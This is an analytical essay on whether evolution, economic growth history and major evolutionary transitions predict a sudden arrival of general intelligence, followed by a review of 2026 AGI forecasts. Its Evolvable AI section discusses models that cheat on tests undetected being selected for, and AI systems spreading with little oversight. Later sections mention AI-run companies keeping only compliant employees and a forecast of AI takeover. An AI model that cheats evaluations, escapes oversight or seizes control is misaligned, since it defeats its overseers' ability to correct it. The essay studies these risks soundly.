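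One reader, commenting on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, suspects that AI has a similar threshold ahead. Language models were trained on much of the internet, but perhaps without gaining the understanding needed to build on it. A model that could identify good material and plan its own learning might suddenly get far more out of the same text. As an analogy, the reader describes two schoolchildren who score 95% and 100% on the same tests. The second is a little more curious and picks slightly better books, and is far ahead by the end of university.

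Pope replies that the human explosion depended on an extremely wasteful process that no developer would copy. To copy it, a developer would have to let a model learn for a billion steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again, millions of times over. Developers instead put most of their effort into one large training run. They do train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing power than the last. If each model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add only a third to the newest model's computing power.

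The way people use AI agents offers a closer parallel. Apart from any notes, an agent loses what it learned on a job when the job ends, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it. If agents kept what they learned, millions of copies could pool their experience. The possible gain is still much smaller than the one Pope describes. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing power to run its agents as to train them. If every unit of computing power taught an agent equally much, saving everything the agents learned would multiply the total learning by eleven, not by 100,000. Developers already train on some of this experience, so part of the gain has arrived.

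Pope also claims that once we understand why human progress suddenly sped up, and see that AI lacks that cause, we have no reason to mention evolution in AI forecasts. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, since the exact cause rarely recurs. Pope is right about the particular mechanism but goes too far, because evolution is still an example of a process that left an enormous resource unused until a small change made it available. Forecasters can reasonably ask whether AI has another such resource.

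In 2023, another of Pope's readers suggested that getting language models to learn from their own work might cause a very fast takeoff in every field at once. Mathematicians locked in a building with paper and pens for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, and AlphaZero improved at Go simply by playing more, but language models couldn't learn this way. A sceptic answered that developers could already build poor versions of such learning, so it would probably improve step by step, like everything else.

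So far the sceptic has been closer to the truth. Models now practise mathematics and programming against automatic checkers, and they have got much better at both without any single model suddenly pulling far ahead of the others in every area. But such practice works only where an agent can recognise a good answer more easily than produce one. Nobody has yet made it work for choosing research questions, so that ability could still jump.

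### Foraging, farming and industry

Robin Hanson, the economist whose side of the old dispute with Yudkowsky Christiano took up, expects no single AI to leap ahead of the rest. He does think the whole economy could speed up enormously. Hanson fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years and found that three periods of steady growth describe it well. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier period:

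| What was growing | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

He combined the old economy's output *x* with the new one's output *y* using the formula

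$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit gave 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for the same land and workers. It gave only 0.094 for industry, perhaps because better farming freed people to work in factories. This gradual switch is why the table dates industry's dominance to 2020. In this model, the world was still halfway through the switch, and the observed doubling time of about 15 years was a blend of the old pace and the new.

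If another growth mode arrived with a similar speed-up, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. In one of Hanson's scenarios, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. He admits it is hard to see how an economy could grow that fast, but adds that a forecast of the industrial revolution would have seemed just as fantastic to a farmer.

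He suggests the cause could be a machine that can do most human mental work. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, as IEEE Spectrum notes, so cheaper steel or energy can't have nearly as large an effect. A new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a computer program takes minutes to copy.

The article compares jobs to land and machine ability to a rising sea. If many jobs lie at about the same height, a small further rise floods them all at once. Hanson expected this because he was thinking of computer copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at almost everything. Today's agents have uneven abilities. They prove theorems but fail at routine computer work, so employers are more likely to automate jobs a few at a time.

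### One paragraph of data

The narrow range of "one to two and a half weeks" comes from one choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four growth modes, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. This second fit splits the industrial revolution into two smaller accelerations, of about 15 times and 4 times. If the next speed-up resembles one of those, output would double every one to four years. Christiano expects a four-year doubling before anything faster, so the same history is consistent with both output doubling within weeks and his "slow takeoff".

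Hanson tested the method by pretending not to know what happened after 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. If output doubles only as many times in the industrial mode as it did in the foraging or farming mode, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Using the number of doublings in the growth of animal brains instead gives a date of 2072. In the final version of his paper, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

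The data may not support even that much. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that a standard set of population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an old book. Hanson's series uses the same figures. His "output" before modern times is also mostly population in another form, because the series assumes that most people lived near subsistence. The data for the foraging mode are even sparser. The only estimate between its beginning and the eve of farming is half a million people about 750,000 years ago.

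Garfinkel's main target was a rival theory, in which growth has been accelerating all along because a larger economy contains more people to think of improvements. In symbols, the growth rate is

$$g = cY^{B}$$

where *Y* is the size of the economy, *c* is a constant and *B* is above zero. David Roodman, who built a version with random shocks for Open Philanthropy, estimates *B* at about 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by 46%, and output eventually reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and got Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had begun to slow within a few years of their paper.

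Garfinkel found almost no sign of steady acceleration before the industrial revolution, and he thinks a single change in the centuries around it fits the data at least as well. Christiano agrees in a reply that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he notes that growth kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with three separate growth modes needs more parameters than one smooth curve. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* reports that the revolution falls almost exactly on the smooth trend, though it calls the analysis very crude. The economy in 1820 was somewhat larger than Roodman's model predicted when fitted to data up to 1700.

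Recent history does little to support either the theory that growth accelerates steadily or the theory that it moves through separate modes. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Anyone who believes in steady acceleration has to explain why it stopped. Steady growth is what the separate-modes theory predicts until the next mode begins, but its supporters have only two transitions between human economies to extrapolate from, and perhaps only one has been measured properly.

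Even a new growth mode could be preceded by warning signs. Suppose an automated sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth is 4% in the first year, which could easily pass for a good year. It is about 10% three years later, 24% after five years and 53% after seven. Someone watching only total output would have little time to react, but someone watching the automated sector would have seen it doubling from the start. They might have doubted that the doubling would continue, and such doubts are usually right because, as Hanson notes, fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they become limited by the size of the economy around them.

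## Are the major transitions in the evolution of life a guide to AI?

The major transitions help somewhat in thinking about how AI systems might be organised, but hardly at all in predicting when general intelligence will arrive. The rise of humans and the growth modes were changes in what people could do, whereas in most major transitions, separate living things became parts of a larger one, and the parts often became simpler.

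### Eight transitions

The theory comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They picked out a few events that changed how evolution itself works. An event could qualify in two ways. Things that once reproduced alone might afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, or life might gain a new way of storing information and passing it on. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, gives their list and explains which items fail to produce a new individual:

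| Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules enclosed in simple cells | New individual |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | New individual |
| RNA | DNA | Information |
| Simple cells such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | New individual |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Information |
| Single cells | Bodies of many cells | New individual |
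| Solitary animals | Colonies | New individual |
| Primate groups | Human societies with language | Information |

In 2015 Szathmáry dropped sex from the list of major transitions and added plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis and descend from free-living bacteria. He also defended using two criteria, because changes in information often make new individuals possible. For example, the cells of a body couldn't specialise until they had a way to pass on which genes to use.

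Samir Okasha, a philosopher, and Matthew Herron, a biologist, would count only the transitions that produced new individuals as major. Saberi agrees. Those transitions all had to solve similar problems, such as getting the parts to cooperate, so a discovery about one may apply to the others. It's much less clear what DNA and language have in common beyond the word "information". Extending the theory to AI raises the same problem, because the analogy is only useful if something learned from the earlier transitions also applies to AI.

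### How cells became a body

Suppose some cells make a glue that holds them together in clumps, where they are harder for predators to eat. Making glue takes energy, so a mutant that makes none can divide faster while the clump still protects it. If these mutants start as 1% of a clump and multiply 1.1 times as fast as the glue-makers in each generation, they will make up 54% of it after 50 generations, and the clump will soon fall apart.

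Most animals avoid this by starting each new body from a single cell. Its descendants are genetically almost identical, so there are no cheats at first, and any that arise by mutation usually die with the body. Many animals also set aside a few cells early on to become eggs or sperm. A skin cell can't found a new body, but the eggs or sperm carry almost the same genes. Natural selection therefore favours skin cells that help the eggs or sperm, which makes division of labour possible.

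Bodies also control their cells, and cancer results when that control fails. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how cells build a surrounding material that suppresses harmful mutants and removes damaged neighbours. Developing mammals produce too many cells, then prune those that haven't formed the right connections.

Cheats can even help to create a new individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) draws on experiments with bacteria that form a mat held together by glue. Cheats, which make no glue, destroy the mat, but they can also leave it and start new ones, much as eggs do. In a 2014 experiment, Rainey and other researchers made this alternation between glue-makers and cheats the only way for mats to reproduce. The bacteria evolved a switch between the two forms. Selection was now acting on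 the mat, and the mats' success at reproducing no longer tracked the success of individual cells.

Biologists call a union of relatives, such as the cells of a body, "fraternal". They call a union of unrelated partners "egalitarian". The standard example is the eukaryotic cell, which formed when one microbe took in another. Unrelated partners can't rely on shared genes, so they have to evolve to reproduce together.

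### Societies of learners

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think AI researchers focus too much on single agents. An agent trained in a small, fixed world finds behaviour that earns reward and repeats it. It then sees nothing new, so it stops learning. The designer can add a reward for curiosity, but still has to decide what the agent should be curious about.

Other agents can solve this problem because they keep changing the world. A beginner who plays only against a grandmaster never wins, so never gets a reward to learn from. Two beginners who play each other each win about half their games. When one finds a good move, the other has to find an answer to it, so the games get harder as both improve. When this process keeps going, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call it "compounding innovation", in which using one discovery creates the conditions for the next.

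Competition alone eventually stops producing new behaviour, though. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, strong players end up with a small set of strategies, each of which loses to another in the set. Imitation can also stop producing anything new, because if inventing is hard and copying is easy, everyone copies and soon there is little new to copy. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore want to combine several mechanisms, including competition for resources, arms races, lasting relationships, imitation and groups that steer their members.

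In a major transition, the resulting body or colony controls much of what its members experience, which lets it solve problems they can't solve alone. For example, every member might gain if all of them cooperated, but any member that cooperated alone would lose out. A signal that reaches all of them can make them switch to cooperating at the same time.

A complete transition may reduce the supply of new ideas. Clever parts are harder to control, so evolution tends to simplify them. Some castes of social insects, for instance, have smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat human culture as the exception, since people still think for themselves and move freely between overlapping groups. They recommend human culture as the model for AI, so their model is the transition that least resembles the others.

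The mechanism proposed by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues is a convincing explanation of why lone agents stop improving. It's less convincing as an account of what AI needs next, because language models have since improved a great deal on problems that developers set and programs check. Thousands of OpenAI agents exchanged millions of messages while working on the Navier–Stokes equations, but they were assembled for one job, whereas a culture would have to keep building on its own results for years. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote that existing multi-agent systems failed at this, which implies that something important is missing, but they don't estimate how long it will take to supply.

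### AI that evolves

In April 2026 Szathmáry himself applied the theory to AI, in a paper with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher. *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS*, is about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires three things:

- Copying: the system, or the information that defines it, can be reproduced.
- Inherited variation: copies differ, and pass their differences on.
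- Selection: some differences lead to more copies.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, says modern AI already meets these conditions. People copy models, alter them and reuse the versions that work best. Variation in AI can also be directed. An agent could work out what it needs in order to spread, then search the internet for suitable code, a bit like bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

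Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people choose which systems get copied, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, systems compete with little oversight, and those best at persisting and spreading are the most successful. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions two existing methods with an evolutionary element. Promptbreeder evolves the instructions given to a language model, and AutoML-Zero evolves learning algorithms. Both fit the breeder scenario, because a person sets the test for what survives.

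The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that breeding of this kind could keep AI tame. It might, but breeders get what they select for, which may not be what they want. Suppose a developer starts with 900 honest models and 10 that cheat on tests without getting caught. If cheating gets a model twice as many copies per round as honesty does, the cheating models make up 92% of the population after ten rounds. *Evolvable AI* therefore recommends changing selection pressures so that they don't reward deception, and restricting which systems can replicate.

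Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks the paper overstates how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer with the precautionary principle that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm. That is a good reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that the danger is near. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh ask for a measurable test of when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls, which would help settle the disagreement.

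It is also doubtful that any of this is a major transition yet. *Evolvable AI* describes a "possible" Life 2.0, and bases its case partly on AI systems growing more complex, processing information in new ways and working in teams. Open Forum objects that the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. It would count as a transition either a new realm of intelligent life or a human–machine partnership so close that it formed a new kind of individual.

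The paper's most useful prediction is that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes this point with approval. Viruses are evidence for it, since some do enormous damage with only a few genes. The prediction makes the distance to general intelligence less important, but it doesn't help us estimate that distance.

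### A subordinate role for humans

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute, asks whether people and AI could become parts of one evolving unit. He calls this an "autogenic" transition because AI, which people make, would come from within the human lineage. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, instead descend from a separate microbe.

Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can produce something that evolves by itself. A facial tumour that kills Tasmanian devils spreads when they bite one another. Its cells descend from those of a single devil that died long ago, and they now evolve as a parasite. Rainey considers three ways in which AI might go further and become part of a new individual:

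1. AI systems persist and influence who does well, without reproducing. Today's language models broadly fit this description. They could change human evolution, but there would be no combined human–AI unit that has offspring.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then form partnerships with people, as in other egalitarian transitions.
3. Children inherit AI from their parents. This needn't involve biology. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey imagined a rule that gives every child an AI derived from the ones its parents used. Families whose people and AI worked well together might then leave more descendants.

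Rainey thinks inheritance from parents is the clearest candidate, but it would be very slow, since 100 human generations take about 2,500 years. The change could happen faster in businesses, which he also uses as an example. Companies compete, but they don't usually have offspring that resemble them. If a company's knowledge and routines were stored in an AI, its owners could copy them into a new company and hire new people to work with it. The market would then favour the combinations of AI and people that copied themselves best, and those might keep only employees who did what the AI told them.

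People wouldn't necessarily control such a unit just because they started it. In the eukaryotic cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. But Michael Hochberg, who wrote *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) with Rainey, told heise that a transition like this would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening". His reason was that past losses of independence also produced more complex and stable forms of organisation, though that would do little to reassure people who value their independence.

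Rainey calls the analysis speculative. It doesn't predict when AI will become more capable, and it doesn't depend on AI having general intelligence. For example, an AI could end up running a company because it was easy to copy, even if the employees were better at most things.

### Counting levels of adaptation

Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, makes a much more definite claim about the distance left. His theory, practopoiesis, describes living things as a chain in which each level changes the next:

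$$\text{evolution} \to \text{genes} \to \text{rules for adapting neurons} \to \text{neural network} \to \text{world}$$

Each arrow is one level of adaptation. A species has all four, and an individual animal has three, because it doesn't rewrite its own genes. A reinforcement learning agent has only two, since its learning algorithm changes its policy and its policy acts on the world. Nikolić argues that two aren't enough:

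1. To control its surroundings, an agent needs at least as many distinct states as the situations it has to handle.
2. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, each with about 24 distinguishable strengths. That gives it about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states.
3. An English speaker's vocabulary allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ five-word sentences of one simple pattern, and she can tell them apart.
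4. So the brain must have another level that rapidly adjusts the network to suit what it perceives. The states of the two levels multiply, giving perhaps 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 10²², which is enough.

The second step is wrong. Nikolić multiplies the number of synapses by the number of strengths, but the number of possible combinations is the number of strengths raised to the power of the number of synapses. Just 12 synapses with 24 strengths each have 24¹², or about 3.7 × 10¹⁶, combinations, which is more than his figure for the whole brain. Even if he is counting stored patterns, each of which takes up memory, a system can tell sentences apart without storing every one, by recognising 15,000 words and keeping track of their order.

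Nikolić also concluded that no new algorithm could bring a two-level agent of reasonable size to human level, and he named Go among the things people did better. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

Levels are harder to count once agents learn how to learn. DeepMind's computer-discovered learning rule came from a process with three levels, in which a search changed the rule, the rule changed the agents' networks, and the networks acted in their environments. A language model arguably has three as well, because training sets its weights, the weights determine how it adapts to the text it is given, and the adapted model acts. None of these systems became generally intelligent by gaining a level.

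A defender of the theory could reply that an animal's levels all stay active throughout its life, while a developer's search and training usually stop before the agent starts work. This is a better argument than the one about sentences. Nikolić discusses H.M., a patient who could no longer form new long-term memories after brain surgery but could still hold a conversation and use what he already knew. Today's agents are in a similar position. On this reading, though, the theory amounts to the familiar complaint that agents don't retain what they learn while working, and it doesn't predict when they will.

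### Transitions in cognition

Other researchers have looked for transitions in the abilities of animals, which is closer to what AI forecasters want to know. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose five, each of which changed how information flows through a nervous system:

- Decentralised, as in the hydra, a small pond animal with a net of nerves and no brain.
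- Centralised, as in flatworms.
- Recurrent, with loops that feed signals back, as in insects.
- Laminated, as in birds.
- Reflective, as in humans.

On this account, natural selection favours a new structure because it is more efficient or more reliable. The structure only later turns out to allow new kinds of thinking to evolve. AI has at least one good parallel in the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a translation system that was faster to train, and developers later used it in chatbots and software agents.

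Saberi argues that these changes are a separate category from the major transitions because they don't produce a new individual, since a bird with a better brain is still one bird. He also compares the list with one by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, which is based on kinds of learning. Animals at the first stage only get used to a stimulus. At later stages they link simple events, link complex combinations of events, imagine things, and finally use symbols and learn from a culture.

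AI isn't going through these transitions in order. Language models are very good with symbols, the last of them, but they don't form lasting associations from their own experience, which a bee does on every trip to a flower. So we can't measure how far AI is from general intelligence by counting the transitions that remain. The theory predicts that some abilities will stay out of reach until the structure changes, however much the old one is trained. This supports the view that AI needs a new method, but it doesn't show which method or whether the gains would come suddenly.

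### Slow, retrospective and about something else

The evolutionary record doesn't show that major transitions have sudden effects. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information in Ecosystem Transformations* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that eukaryotes appeared perhaps 1.6 billion years ago and then remained a minor part of life for a "boring billion" years. Large animals and plants needed eukaryotic cells, but also further changes, such as more oxygen in the air. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026), which uses the eukaryotic cell as an analogy for AI, notes that the cell itself took several innovations and that biologists still don't know their order.

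Those long delays don't mean that a transition involving AI would be slow. Evolution depends on rounds of copying, which vary enormously in length. Suppose a variant starts as one in a million and gains 10% on its rivals each round. It makes up half the population after about 145 rounds, which is some 3,600 years for people with 25-year generations and less than five months for software copied daily. We can learn little from biology about how often AI systems would be copied or how strong the selection would be.

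A bigger problem is that biologists chose their transitions knowing what came afterwards. An observer a billion years ago would have had little reason to pick out eukaryotes, and nobody can count the partnerships between microbes that looked promising and died out. The transitions on the list happened about once every 500 million years, which works out to a chance of roughly one in five million in any century. That would be a silly forecast for AI, but there is no obvious way to get a better one from the same list.

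Robin and colleagues suggest that information created by computer algorithms, which people may be unable to reproduce or understand without the machines, could lead to a merger of biological and artificial life. They also note that new ways of handling information may bring only small benefits at first. This would be a reason to expect a gradual start, though they don't say how long it would last.

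The analogy's main weakness is that forming a new individual is different from gaining general intelligence. Ant colonies are a standard example of a major transition, but no ant became generally intelligent as a result. A human–AI company could start to reproduce using today's models, and a single program could become generally intelligent without ever copying itself. Human language is the item on the list most clearly connected with a large gain in intelligence, but Okasha and Herron would remove it because it didn't create a new individual.

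## When do forecasters expect general intelligence, and how sudden do they think its arrival will be?

Forecasts of general intelligence run from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of that range comes from how the questions are worded, and some from who answers them. In the autumn of 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier. Fewer people have estimated numerically how sudden the arrival would be, and AI researchers are divided on whether progress would accelerate sharply afterwards.

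### What each forecast predicts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its definition of AGI requires a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

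The "if" matters. An even chance overall is 62.5% of that 80%, which falls halfway between the 50% date of 2050 and the 75% date of 2065. So the panel's unconditional median is nearer 2057. (This treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.)

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

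Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two AGI questions. The easier one requires a single system to pass a fairly basic Turing test, solve common-sense language puzzles, do well on a school maths exam and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one's requirements include assembling a model car, which takes a robot.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published by the project in August, makes its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by governments slowing AI down would not make them wrong.

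Shane Legg, who devised universal intelligence with Hutter and co-founded DeepMind, gives a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. By this he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

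| Forecaster | Event | Date asked | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | December 2024 | 2042 | |
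| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation automatable | December 2024 | 2098 | |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | August 2028 | |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 | 25% by 2029 (early 2026) |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | August 2026 | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | September 2026 | 2028 | |

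The July medians come from Metaculus's list of questions, and the 25% figure comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

### Fifty-six years between two wordings

The researchers in the table's AI Impacts survey expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2042, but they didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, let alone 56 years later. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Respondents may picture a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation", and something smaller when they read "task".

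The gap has appeared in more than one year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. For the previous round, in 2023, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and quoting a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much closer to what the surveyed researchers said than a single year would be.

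The choice of respondents also matters, though apparently less. At around the same time, the newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 of its followers using nearly the same definition as the "every task" question. Half of them expected such machines by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. That is 12 years earlier than the researchers' estimate. AI Digest's readers were mostly newcomers to the field, and three-quarters of them gave AI more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad. The AI Impacts sample is probably skewed the other way, with too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied.

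An automated coder could fall far short of AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines it. An AI could replace every programmer at Anthropic and still be very bad at law, where every model scored zero on SemiAnalysis's test in November. Someone who thinks coding skill will spread slowly to other work could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

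But these groups probably also disagree about AI itself, not only about how to define general intelligence. Metaculus's harder question includes a physical task, which the Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out, yet the Metaculus median is 18 years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the institute's question requires more breadth.

### Counting doublings to an automated coder

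The AI Futures Project used to forecast the automated coder from METR's time horizons. It now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace them. Its simplest model assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

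*U* is the speed-up and *d* is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these figures, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

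The forecast date changes surprisingly little with the starting point. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the gain would be a fifth as large, but the date would be only a year later. The assumption that doubling continues matters much more, and part of the evidence for it is how much faster Anthropic's employees feel they work. By October, they were reporting a 12-fold gain in productivity, which gives a wait of four months under the formula. If they exaggerated threefold, the wait is 13 months, ending in late 2027.

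### Revisions in the autumn of 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. While his team was writing *AI 2027*, his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland then brought their dates forward again in early 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. The August update moved them slightly earlier still. The November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

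That update responded to METR's report on Anthropic, and it wasn't the only one. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes new predictions from Paul Christiano, who thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He may still believe progress will be continuous, since he may see the doubled pace of research as the kind of early warning he always expected. But his prediction shows that even gradual progress offers little reassurance.

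Zvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. These revisions shouldn't count as independent evidence, since they all respond to one report, which outsiders can't fully check.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast before the report came out. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be 5 to 10 years away. By October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments and the public to take the subject seriously, which is a reason to discount that language a little.

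Legg's forecast was stable until November. He first gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 blog post and repeated it in 2023, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still "comfortable" with 50% for minimal AGI in September 2026. A 50% chance spread over 17 years is about 4% a year, but spread over the little more than two years left, it is about 26% a year. The same number therefore implied far more confidence that AGI was imminent, unless "minimal" AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

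Inc. Russia reports that he has raised the figure to 65%, during November's run of AI results in mathematics and physics. It doesn't quote him or say whether he meant minimal AGI, so the new figure is less certain than the old one.

### What researchers say about suddenness

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), and most expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI, but not quickly. Müller and Bostrom asked them to suppose that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after that. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

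In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers judged the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A majority gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, but only around three in ten called it likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, consider the idea in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

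For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a panel of experts predicted what share of its own members would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. They predicted 23%. The report first presented this widely quoted figure as the chance that experts gave to the scenario itself. But an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, and so gives the rapid scenario no chance, would still answer 23% if she expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out.

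The main argument for a jump assumes that AI is missing some method, so opinions on whether it needs a new idea bear indirectly on how sudden general intelligence would be. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% said current methods are enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The two surveys' samples and wording differ too much to show that opinion has shifted.

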